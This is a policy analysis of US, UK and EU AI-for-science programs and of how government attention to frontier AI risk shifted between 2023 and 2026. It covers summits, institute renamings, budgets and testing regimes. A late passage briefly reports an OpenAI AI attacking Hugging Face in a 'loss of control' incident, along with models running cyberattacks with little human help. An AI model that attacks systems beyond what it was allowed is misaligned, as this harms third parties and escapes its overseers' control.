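| EU strategy | 1: the safety of AI in biotechnology | 8: economic security (3), AI systems (2), national security, research security, a report's title | 6: the dangers of AI (3), investors, patients, the climate |

The totals are not directly comparable because the order is much shorter than the other two. Counting words can also mislead. British ministers never used "safety" about AI, yet they promised a framework for the "safe deployment" of the most autonomous systems. The order doesn't contain the word "safety" either, but it has the most detailed security rules.

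### Genesis controls who gets in

The White House order tells the DOE to:

- follow classification rules, which determine who may see secret data;
- vet users and collaborators to the "highest standards" before giving them access;
- make outside partners comply with export controls, which limit the transfer of sensitive technology abroad;
- set strict cybersecurity standards for outsiders who use its data, models or computers.

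These rules make misuse harder, because someone who wants to build a weapon is less likely to get an account. They do less to stop an authorised user from making a mistake, or an agent from carrying out its task in a way nobody intended. According to the Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data*, the department has also launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative. Vetting users cannot control how people use a model that anyone can download, so open releases need their own safety checks.

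In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) pointed out that federal rules can govern research that the government funds, but a private scientist might combine a federal model with experiments in an independent laboratory. They added that the government's own biosafety rules were unfinished. In May 2025 Trump had ordered officials to replace the policy on "dual-use" research, meaning work that could help both medicine and weapons, and to revise or replace the rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Two agencies had since banned funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, but several of the other updates were still missing when the commentary was written in December.

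The Department of Energy has since gone further than the order required. Its April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, promises open tools and benchmarks to test each model's robustness, scientific validity and safety. However, the fact sheet does not define safety or explain what would happen to a model that failed.

The Department of Energy also offers practical advice to the teams that won Genesis awards. Its *AI Security and Safety* starts with nine questions to answer before connecting data or tools to an AI system. The first two are what data the system will receive and whether the exact service is approved to handle them. These are sensible questions, since a researcher may have permission to use a chatbot but not to paste unpublished results into it. The document leaves the binding rules to each institution.

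Other plans make safety testing more important. The Department of Energy's (2026) outline of ModCon, the consortium of national laboratories, companies and universities that builds AI models for Genesis, lists both "Safety, security, assurance" and a "Self-improving models harness" among its deliverables. The idea of self-improving models goes back to the July 2025 law that gave the department $150 million for AI models and called for "self-improving" ones, as Sokhansanj and Arnold note. The list does not specify whether this means models that retrain on the results of each experiment, which would worry few people, or AI that designs better AI, which is one of the main ways researchers fear people could lose control.

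### Britain promised a framework

The UK government's main safety promise was to produce a framework for AI systems that do science from start to finish. The framework would also cover biological security. Ministers set no deadline, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign of a finished framework.

The strategy said this work would draw on ARIA's *AI Scientist Call* (2025), a funding call for working systems that could form hypotheses, design and run laboratory experiments, and interpret the results. ARIA judged applicants on four criteria: the system's capability and automation, the research problem, what the agency would learn, and cost. None concerned safety or biosecurity. The first criterion favoured systems that could complete more of the work "without human intervention". This makes sense for testing autonomy, but it gives applicants no reason to build in points where a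 person must approve the next step.

ARIA also published answers to applicants' questions, only one of which was about ethics. It concerned anonymised medical images, and ARIA reserved the right to ask for further approvals or safeguards once it knew more about the datasets. ARIA had opened the call five weeks before ministers published the strategy, so it could not have used the framework at that point. But it was due to choose the winners eight days after publication and sign contracts in December, which left some time to add conditions.

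ARIA's *AI in Science* reports 245 applications, the largest response to any ARIA call, and the agency doubled the budget to £6 million to support 12 projects. One system will design tests for pathogens. Another, called Hermes, is a "self-improving AI scientist" that will look for better ways to deliver DNA. Both could be useful in medicine, and a biosecurity check would be reasonable in both areas. Ordinary laboratory safety law still applies to the experiments, but it was written for human researchers.

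The projects could still help officials write the framework. Each team must attempt one problem its system should solve and one it may fail at, and record what people did in each attempt. ARIA also invited teams to report how many laboratory instruments their AI could operate and how many experimental steps it could plan accurately. Those figures would help regulators decide how much supervision such a system needs. The projects were due to start in January 2026 and last no more than nine months, so most of the evidence should now exist.

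### The EU names a danger but assigns no action

Of the three, only the European Commission describes misuse directly. Its strategy warns that biological AI models are improving quickly, that people could use them for good or ill, and that this calls for "special mitigation measures". But none of the actions it lists is such a measure.

A footnote in the strategy refers developers of general-purpose models to the AI Act and its code of practice. Those rules help with chatbots that can answer biology questions, but the Act leaves out many specialised models like Evo 2. A model built to design viruses could therefore pose the danger the strategy describes and still fall outside the rules.

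The Commission made four other promises related to safety:

- The Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, will create a hub to monitor and evaluate AI models in important scientific fields. It is due in 2027.
- The Commission will keep updating its guidelines on generative AI in research, which deal with problems such as invented citations and plagiarism.
- It will ask its ethics advisers for an opinion on AI in science.
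- RAISE will support research on making AI safe, although its €17 million call for research on AI itself did not ask for any.

The hub is the part of the strategy most relevant to frontier risk because it could test what scientific models can do. The strategy lists assessing their capabilities only as something the hub's work "may include". It is too early to conclude that the hub is behind schedule. The Commission will report on the whole strategy by the end of 2027.

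### Detecting pathogens and designing weapons

Some science projects reduce the dangers of AI even though their sponsors do not present them as AI safety. One of the Genesis challenges that the White House announced in July 2026 aims to detect biological threats early. Six agencies and departments will use AI to combine genetic data, medical records, environmental samples and public information. A strange DNA sequence in a city's wastewater might mean little by itself, but it would be a reason to investigate if nearby hospitals also reported unusual cases of pneumonia. The agencies also want to trace threats to their source and design countermeasures faster.

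This would help whether an outbreak came from nature, a laboratory accident or an attacker who had used AI. A few weeks' warning could save many lives, and the prospect of being identified may deter some attackers, though it would not remove anyone's ability to make a pathogen.

The Genesis challenge on designing weapon parts with AI agents, from the same announcement, raises the risk of accidents rather than misuse in the usual sense, since a government that designs weapons legally is not misusing AI. An agent might miss a flaw, or learn to pass a simulated test without designing a sound part. The agencies plan to use validated simulations, and certification is also a check on bad designs. But they want to shorten certification, and the announcement does not explain which decisions people will still make. The order's rules on access and secrecy would protect the designs from spies, but would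 not show whether an agent had made a mistake.

### Safety research funded as science

Governments also pay for AI safety research directly, usually outside their AI for science programs. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, almost ten times what the agency spends on AI scientists (ARIA, 2025). The programme set out to combine scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs, so that a "gatekeeper" AI could identify and limit the risks of other AI agents.

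Suppose an agent controls part of an electricity grid, and a model of the grid predicts what each action would do. Before acting, the agent must prove that the action will keep the voltage within safe limits, and a gatekeeper blocks any action without a valid proof. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, so the approach needs physicists and engineers as well as computer scientists. It would be much harder to apply to an agent that talks to people, because nobody has a reliable mathematical model of what people will do.

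ARIA announced a change of direction for the programme in November 2025. ARIA's *Insights* later described £22 million for eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that commercial-grade software and hardware work as intended. Such proofs could remove flaws that hackers or AI agents might exploit. They would make the systems around an AI safer, but would not show that the AI itself has safe goals.

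AISI funds research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* describes grants of £50,000 to £1 million from AISI and other funders. The programme invites proposals from fields such as cryptography, cognitive science and computational complexity theory. Complexity theory is relevant because it studies how someone with little computing power can check the work of a much more powerful system.

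The 2025 US AI Action Plan recommended a research program on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and on controlling AI systems, led by the military research agency DARPA with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. So governments treat some safety questions as science, though none of the three texts on AI for science sets aside money for them.

### Does it matter that the texts are so quiet?

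A science ministry could reasonably argue that frontier risk is the job of other parts of government. A plan for better materials data need not repeat a country's policy on bioweapons, and specialists may handle the risks better than officials who distribute research grants. This argument is strongest in Britain. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year, while the science strategy's £137 million comes to about £34 million a year if spread evenly over four years. AISI also has priority access to the public supercomputers that scientists use, and it examines leading AI models before their release.

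American officials can also point to the AI Action Plan, which would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The plan would enforce this requirement rather than trust institutions to comply. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* calls this a key biosecurity measure. The requirement would cover biologists with Genesis awards even without being mentioned in the Genesis order.

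But this defence works only if the other institutions cover what the science programs build, which includes more than databases. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* lists "frontier-class AI models and autonomous agents" as the first of the mission's five pillars. The Department of Energy says the mission's agents run on the best reasoning models from American companies and will form hypotheses, carry out experiments and manage production. The department will also adapt frontier models for its own work, including at the agency responsible for nuclear warheads. Another Genesis challenge calls for autonomous laboratories that scientists can operate from anywhere in the country.

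Testing the original model is not enough in such cases. A company may show that its model refuses dangerous requests, but further training can weaken those refusals, and new data or a connection to a robot can give the model abilities that the company never tested. Biology is a particular concern. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus than they were with only the internet. Carrying out such a plan still requires difficult laboratory work, but an autonomous laboratory could do part of it, so its operators need to control which experiments it accepts as well as who can log in.

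There is little public evidence that the specialists are filling this gap. The Genesis order does not mention CAISI, and the British strategy does not mention AISI, although both belonged to the same department at the time. Only the EU connects the two subjects, by telling its evaluation hub to work closely with the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models.

CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, joined Genesis in 2026. But the work GovCIO Media describes is about AI agents that protect power grids, water systems and hospitals from hackers, and there is no public sign that CAISI tests the mission's own models. In the summer of 2026, AISI advertised for a Research Scientist (Biological Models), which suggests that it intends to study the kind of specialised model that science programs fund. The advertisement does not commit AISI to testing the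 models Britain funds.

The national laboratories may be doing more about frontier risk than they publish. They have decades of experience with dangerous materials and secret work, and some are studying autonomy. GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal AI Enters a Storming Phase Under the Genesis Mission* reports that PNNL is investing in "assured autonomy" (reliable and safe autonomous systems) and forming a team of experts on automated experiments. This work might protect people better than a paragraph in an executive order would.

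A program's silence about frontier risk shows almost nothing when the program funds a database of alloys. The omission is more serious when public money pays for agents that run experiments, because no outside body has a clear duty to test them. Governments could fix this without rewriting their strategies by making an independent safety test a condition of funding for any agent that can operate laboratory equipment or design biological sequences.

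## Did the science rationale draw attention away from frontier risk?

The charge against the science rationale is that governments paid less attention to frontier risk after 2023 because of the promise of discovery. Even if attention did fall, it could have fallen for many other reasons, such as an election or a weak economy. The science programs barely mention loss of control, but that doesn't prove that governments paid less attention to frontier risk or that the promise of discovery was the reason.

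### Three measures of attention

Governments show what they care about through the mandates they give institutions, the money they spend and the agendas they set for summits and speeches. Attention to an issue can rise by one of these measures and fall by another. Leaders can easily change an agenda in an afternoon, so agendas change with fashion and reveal little about what officials do. Budgets are better evidence, because money spent on one thing is not available for another. Mandates determine who has the authority and the experts to act when something goes wrong, but an institution may lack the staff to carry out its mandate.

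Frontier risk was prominent in both mandates and agendas in late 2023. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made safe and secure AI the first of its eight principles, and the White House called for standardised evaluations of AI systems. Two days later, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the EU warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They named deliberate misuse and problems of control, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to support a network of researchers on frontier AI safety. The declaration mentions the use of AI in science once, in a list of benefits that also includes food security and clean energy.

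The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced a more specific result. Sixteen developers, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, signed a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. But the agenda was already widening. According to CEPA, a think tank on relations between Europe and the United States, the summit also took up how countries use AI across the economy.

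The summit's name had changed to the AI Action Summit by February 2025, when France hosted the third meeting. That meeting's statement set six priorities, covering access, trustworthy AI, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation.

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, but the only risk it promised to keep addressing was that to information integrity.

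Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris statement. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* recounts that US Vice President JD Vance opened his remarks by declaring that he was not there to talk about AI safety. Part of the British government's objection, by contrast, was that the statement did not deal well enough with "harder questions around national security". The statement is therefore poor evidence that British ministers had lost interest in the dangers of AI.

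India hosted the fourth summit, in Delhi in February 2026, to move the conversation towards "demonstrable impact" and inclusive growth, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). AI in science is one of the seven pillars of the summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026). The passage on security favours voluntary measures led by industry. The United States, Britain and China endorsed the declaration, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations.

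The table counts two words in the main text of three declarations, including plurals and compounds such as "risk-based".

| Declaration | "Risk" | "Safety" | Place of AI in science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 18 | 12 | One item in a list of benefits |
| Paris, 2025 | 1 | 4 | Not among the six priorities |
| Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 0 | One of seven pillars |

CEPA compared the wording of the Bletchley and Delhi declarations and attributed the change to growth and competition. Its article is a short commentary, not a systematic study, but the Paris statement supports its interpretation. Risk had almost disappeared from the summits a year before science became a pillar, and in Delhi science shared the agenda with skills, energy and economic growth. Larger studies of policy texts do not settle the question either. For instance, *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* counted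 governments' aims, but a count cannot show whether science drew attention away from safety.

Wider participation may explain part of the change. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) notes how much participation had grown by the Delhi meeting. Many of the newcomers have no frontier AI companies and worry more about whether they can afford to use AI. A declaration that nearly 90 participants can endorse will tend to leave out whatever divides them. Some work on safety continued outside the main text. Fortune (2026) lists voluntary commitments on frontier AI among the summit's safety results.

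### The repeal of Biden's order

Attention fell most clearly in Washington. When Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025, he called its requirement that frontier developers share safety test results one of Biden's most "radical practices". Loesel (2026), an analyst at a Florida think tank, writes that Trump feared the requirement would slow innovation and hand the lead in AI to China.

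Three days later, Trump signed an order setting out a new policy. Its policy statement, reproduced in the U.S. Code, gives the aim as "global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and doesn't mention scientific discovery. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform.

In May 2025 the administration also withdrew a Biden-era export rule. According to the Harvard Law Review, the rule would have created a control category for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Within four months, the government had thus given up a reporting requirement and a tool for controlling exports, and it replaced neither at the time.

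### New names for two safety institutes

Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that "security" better described its work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. The institute would leave bias and freedom of speech to other teams. He told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the institute had always had.

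The letter does not suggest that ministers had stopped worrying about frontier risk. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come "from the models themselves", and wrote that the country must not ignore it. He told AISI to take a leading role in testing open and closed models, wherever they came from. AISI was also working with defence scientists to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, which could help either a laboratory or a weapons program.

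Dropping bias from the mandate did not reduce AISI's attention to frontier risk, because bias was a separate problem. A new team on criminal misuse could have drawn staff away from frontier risk, but AISI was growing at the time.

The American change went further. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into CAISI in June 2025, and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the center several tasks:

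- act as industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI;
- evaluate risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons;
- compare American AI with that of adversaries, and look for hidden flaws in foreign systems;
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

The headline calls the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science", but the statement does not otherwise appeal to scientific discovery. It also leaves loss of human control off its list of national security risks, although the list gives only examples.

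Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's school of government, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks towards innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an announcement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes a statement welcoming the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". CAISI's list of tasks supports both views, since it kept the job of testing for dangerous capabilities but also gained a duty to champion the industry whose products it tests.

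### What the budgets show

The UK government started AISI's predecessor with £100 million in 2023 and gave AISI £240 million in the 2025 spending review. The 2025 sum was about 1.75 times £137 million, the most the science strategy could receive. By January 2026, AISI had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models.

The comparison between AISI's budget and the £137 million for science is rough, because the £137 million does not cover the public supercomputers that researchers also benefit from, and AISI spends part of its budget on matters other than frontier risk. But ministers settled AISI's budget five months before they published the science strategy, and the strategy did not reduce it.

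American spending was much lower. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Its funding was therefore already at this level before Trump returned to office, CAISI got its current name and the Genesis Mission began.

IFP, the think tank that wants Genesis to narrow its goals, puts CAISI's actual operating budget at about $15 million, counting a $10 million federal loan it could draw on over two years. IFP estimates that a minimal version of CAISI would need $26 million a year, and that one able to carry out all its tasks under the US AI Action Plan would need $84 million. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing AI as Britain does, CAISI would have $850 million.

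The main Genesis call for research, at $293 million, was almost twenty times CAISI's budget. But that testing budget was small before Genesis existed, and nobody cut it to pay for the mission, so the ratio does not show that science displaced safety.

Michael Kratsios, who coordinates the agencies taking part in Genesis, told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", partly because companies can pay AI experts far more than the government does. A bill before Congress would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to that effect because nobody yet knew the right figure. The administration had already requested $27 million for 2027.

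### How the subject returned in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed that AI models could carry out large cyberattacks with little human help. IFP describes the federal government as "largely unprepared". The White House hurriedly assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. The agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure lacked access to Mythos weeks after its release.

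Trump's advisers argued for months over what to do; some were more worried about cyberattacks and others about burdening the industry, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026). Trump postponed a signing ceremony in May because he feared the policy would weaken America's technological lead, PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported. He signed an order on June 2.

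The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up a process with three main steps. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Finally, officials and the developer can choose which partners get early access, so that, for example, banks or hospitals can repair their systems first.

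The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The White House denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The order covers only hacking ability and mentions neither CAISI nor loss of human control.

Ten days later, the government went much further when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it had to shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. Bloomberg Government's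 *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export-control law unprecedented. Lawfare reported in October that the models had returned on July 1.

It isn't certain that safety was the reason for the directive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the directive apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and that it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the government use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the directive was the same approval system that the June order had ruled out.

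The pressure extended to OpenAI, which confirmed on June 26 that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI had attacked Hugging Face, an incident Obernolte described in Congress as a "loss of control". Officials finalised the details of the voluntary tests in early August, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). More than a month later they still had not published the framework, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

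Frontier risk had clearly returned to the agenda, and federal agencies gained new tasks, but they were slower to gain expertise. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, telling Politico that officials had dismissed the risks and so had neither prepared nor hired the experts they needed. His work for Biden means he is hardly neutral, but CAISI's flat budget supports his claim. If he is right, the fall in attention in 2025, whatever caused it, left the government less prepared and short of experts.

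### Does the timing fit?

The EU, Britain and the United States all launched their science programs in November 2025, five months after the last of the main American and British changes, so the launches could not have caused those changes.

| Date | Decision | Reasons officials gave | Place of scientific discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Innovation and rivalry with China | None in the new statement of policy |
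| February 2025 | Kyle renames AISI | A clearer focus on security | None, beyond a reference to AI's potential |
| June 2025 | Lutnick creates CAISI | Innovation, security and less regulation | One word in the headline |
| November 2025 | The three science programs start | Discovery, growth and leadership | Lead reason in their main texts |
| June 2026 | Trump orders a testing framework | Cybersecurity and innovation | None |

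The programs therefore cannot have caused the repeal or either renaming. The rhetoric is harder to rule out as a cause, because the Department of Energy and Google DeepMind were already promoting AI for scientific discovery in 2024. In his letter about AISI, Kyle pointed to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, but science was only a minor supporting reason there. If talk of discovery had persuaded officials to play down risk, they would probably have used it to defend their decisions, and they barely did.

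Stated reasons are not always the real ones. After a year of hearing about cures, a minister might find a danger easier to neglect without ever citing the cures as a reason. The timing also leaves open whether the programs kept attention lower after November 2025 than it would otherwise have been, even if they did not cause the original fall.

### Other explanations

A change of government best explains the repeal, which the new president had promised in his campaign and carried out on his first day. A change of government explains much less in Britain, where the same government that renamed AISI later gave it more money, and does not explain why the French hosts of the Paris summit chose a different theme.

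Rivalry with China appears in the reasons for the repeal, in the new policy of dominance and in CAISI's task of studying foreign models. But rivalry can also increase attention to risk. A government that regards its best models as strategic assets will want to know what they can do and who is using them, and the June directive applied specifically to foreigners. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) describes the directive in these terms. Rivalry may therefore explain the shift in Washington's concerns better than it explains the decline in them.

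The pursuit of growth best explains why the summits moved away from safety. France brought a €109 billion investment commitment to the Paris summit, and CEPA found that leaders in Delhi treated AI as an economic asset to win. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes a shift from safety to spreading and adopting the technology. Growth also explains why discovery became more prominent at the same time, since British and European officials wanted discoveries largely for economic reasons. The pursuit of growth could therefore have caused both trends without one causing the other.

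Lobbying is the hardest explanation to test, because much of it happens in private. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute called the Delhi agenda "AI-industry approved", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. She inferred this from the declaration's wide endorsement, especially by the United States. That is weak evidence, since governments have their own reasons to like a text that commits them to nothing. The heads of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended the summit, but this does not show what they asked for.

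Lobbying and the science rationale also overlap, because a company that wants lighter rules may find that the promise of cancer cures is its most popular argument. If lobbying turned out to matter, researchers would then need to find out whether lobbyists had relied on arguments about scientific discovery or on arguments about jobs, China and growth.

### Three views of the relationship

#### Discovery displaced concern about risk

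The closest arguments to this view are the AI Now Institute's complaint that promoters use future solutions to excuse present harms and Carvao's argument about priorities. Neither shows that scientific discovery in particular pushed frontier risk aside, but supporters of the view can make a reasonable case. Senior officials have limited time, and new medicines are a more pleasant topic than pathogens. Promising new medicines also makes a retreat from safety sound constructive, as in the "Pro-Science" headline. And a government that has told the public AI will cure diseases may hesitate to announce that the same models are dangerous.

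Attention to frontier risk rose in 2026 while the science programs grew. The White House announced more than $5 billion for Genesis in July, between the Anthropic directive and the completion of the testing framework, and Kratsios supported a larger budget for CAISI. If the science rationale had drawn attention away from risk, attention should have stayed low, and the officials who run the science programs should have resisted more testing.

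Those who think the science rationale drew attention away from risk could answer that it took a shock to overcome the effect. They could also point out that the June order covers hacking but not biology, the field where hopes for discovery and fears of weapons are closest together. If enthusiasm for science shields any danger from scrutiny, biological risk is the most likely one. But the models that alarmed Washington were dangerous because they could hack, which explains the order's focus, and biosecurity was already part of CAISI's mandate.

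#### Science and safety help each other

British ministers have argued that benefiting from AI depends on making it safe. Kyle wrote that the country could not take advantage of AI without reducing its risks, and a year later the government called safe AI "a precondition for growth". When AISI opened a £5 million fund for security research in March 2025, the UK government argued that the work would increase public confidence and so speed up the use of AI. A focus on scientific discovery can also help safety, since a model's skill at biology is a reason to test it.

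This view predicts that governments will expand science and safety together. Britain roughly fits, since AISI and the science strategy both received money in 2025, as did AISI and the AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. The United States fits badly, because it promised billions for science while its testing budget stayed flat. American officials acted after models had proved dangerous, not because a science program needed safe tools. The British argument is also mainly about confidence and growth, so it would be almost as strong if AI never made a discovery.

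#### The two moved independently

CEPA explains the change at the summits without referring to science, so its account is compatible with this view. IFP's position also fits, since it supports both Genesis and a much larger CAISI and treats their budgets as separate questions. A second article in Just Security argues that even the June 2026 order was not a "pivot", because it relies on the same broad executive discretion and alliances with companies as the administration's other policies. If so, the treatment of frontier risk comes from how this administration governs and has little to do with its hopes for research.

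On this view, attention to frontier risk should rise and fall with elections, incidents and international rivalry, regardless of science budgets. The American record fits this view best. The reporting requirement disappeared after an election, and testing resumed after a jump in hacking ability, while CAISI's annual funding was $10 million both before and after Genesis began.

But attention to science and attention to frontier risk are unlikely to be completely independent. Kratsios has a role in both Genesis and the testing framework, and Congress funds both science and CAISI. Frontier models are also both research tools and subjects of safety tests. When Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, scientists using them lost access along with everyone else.
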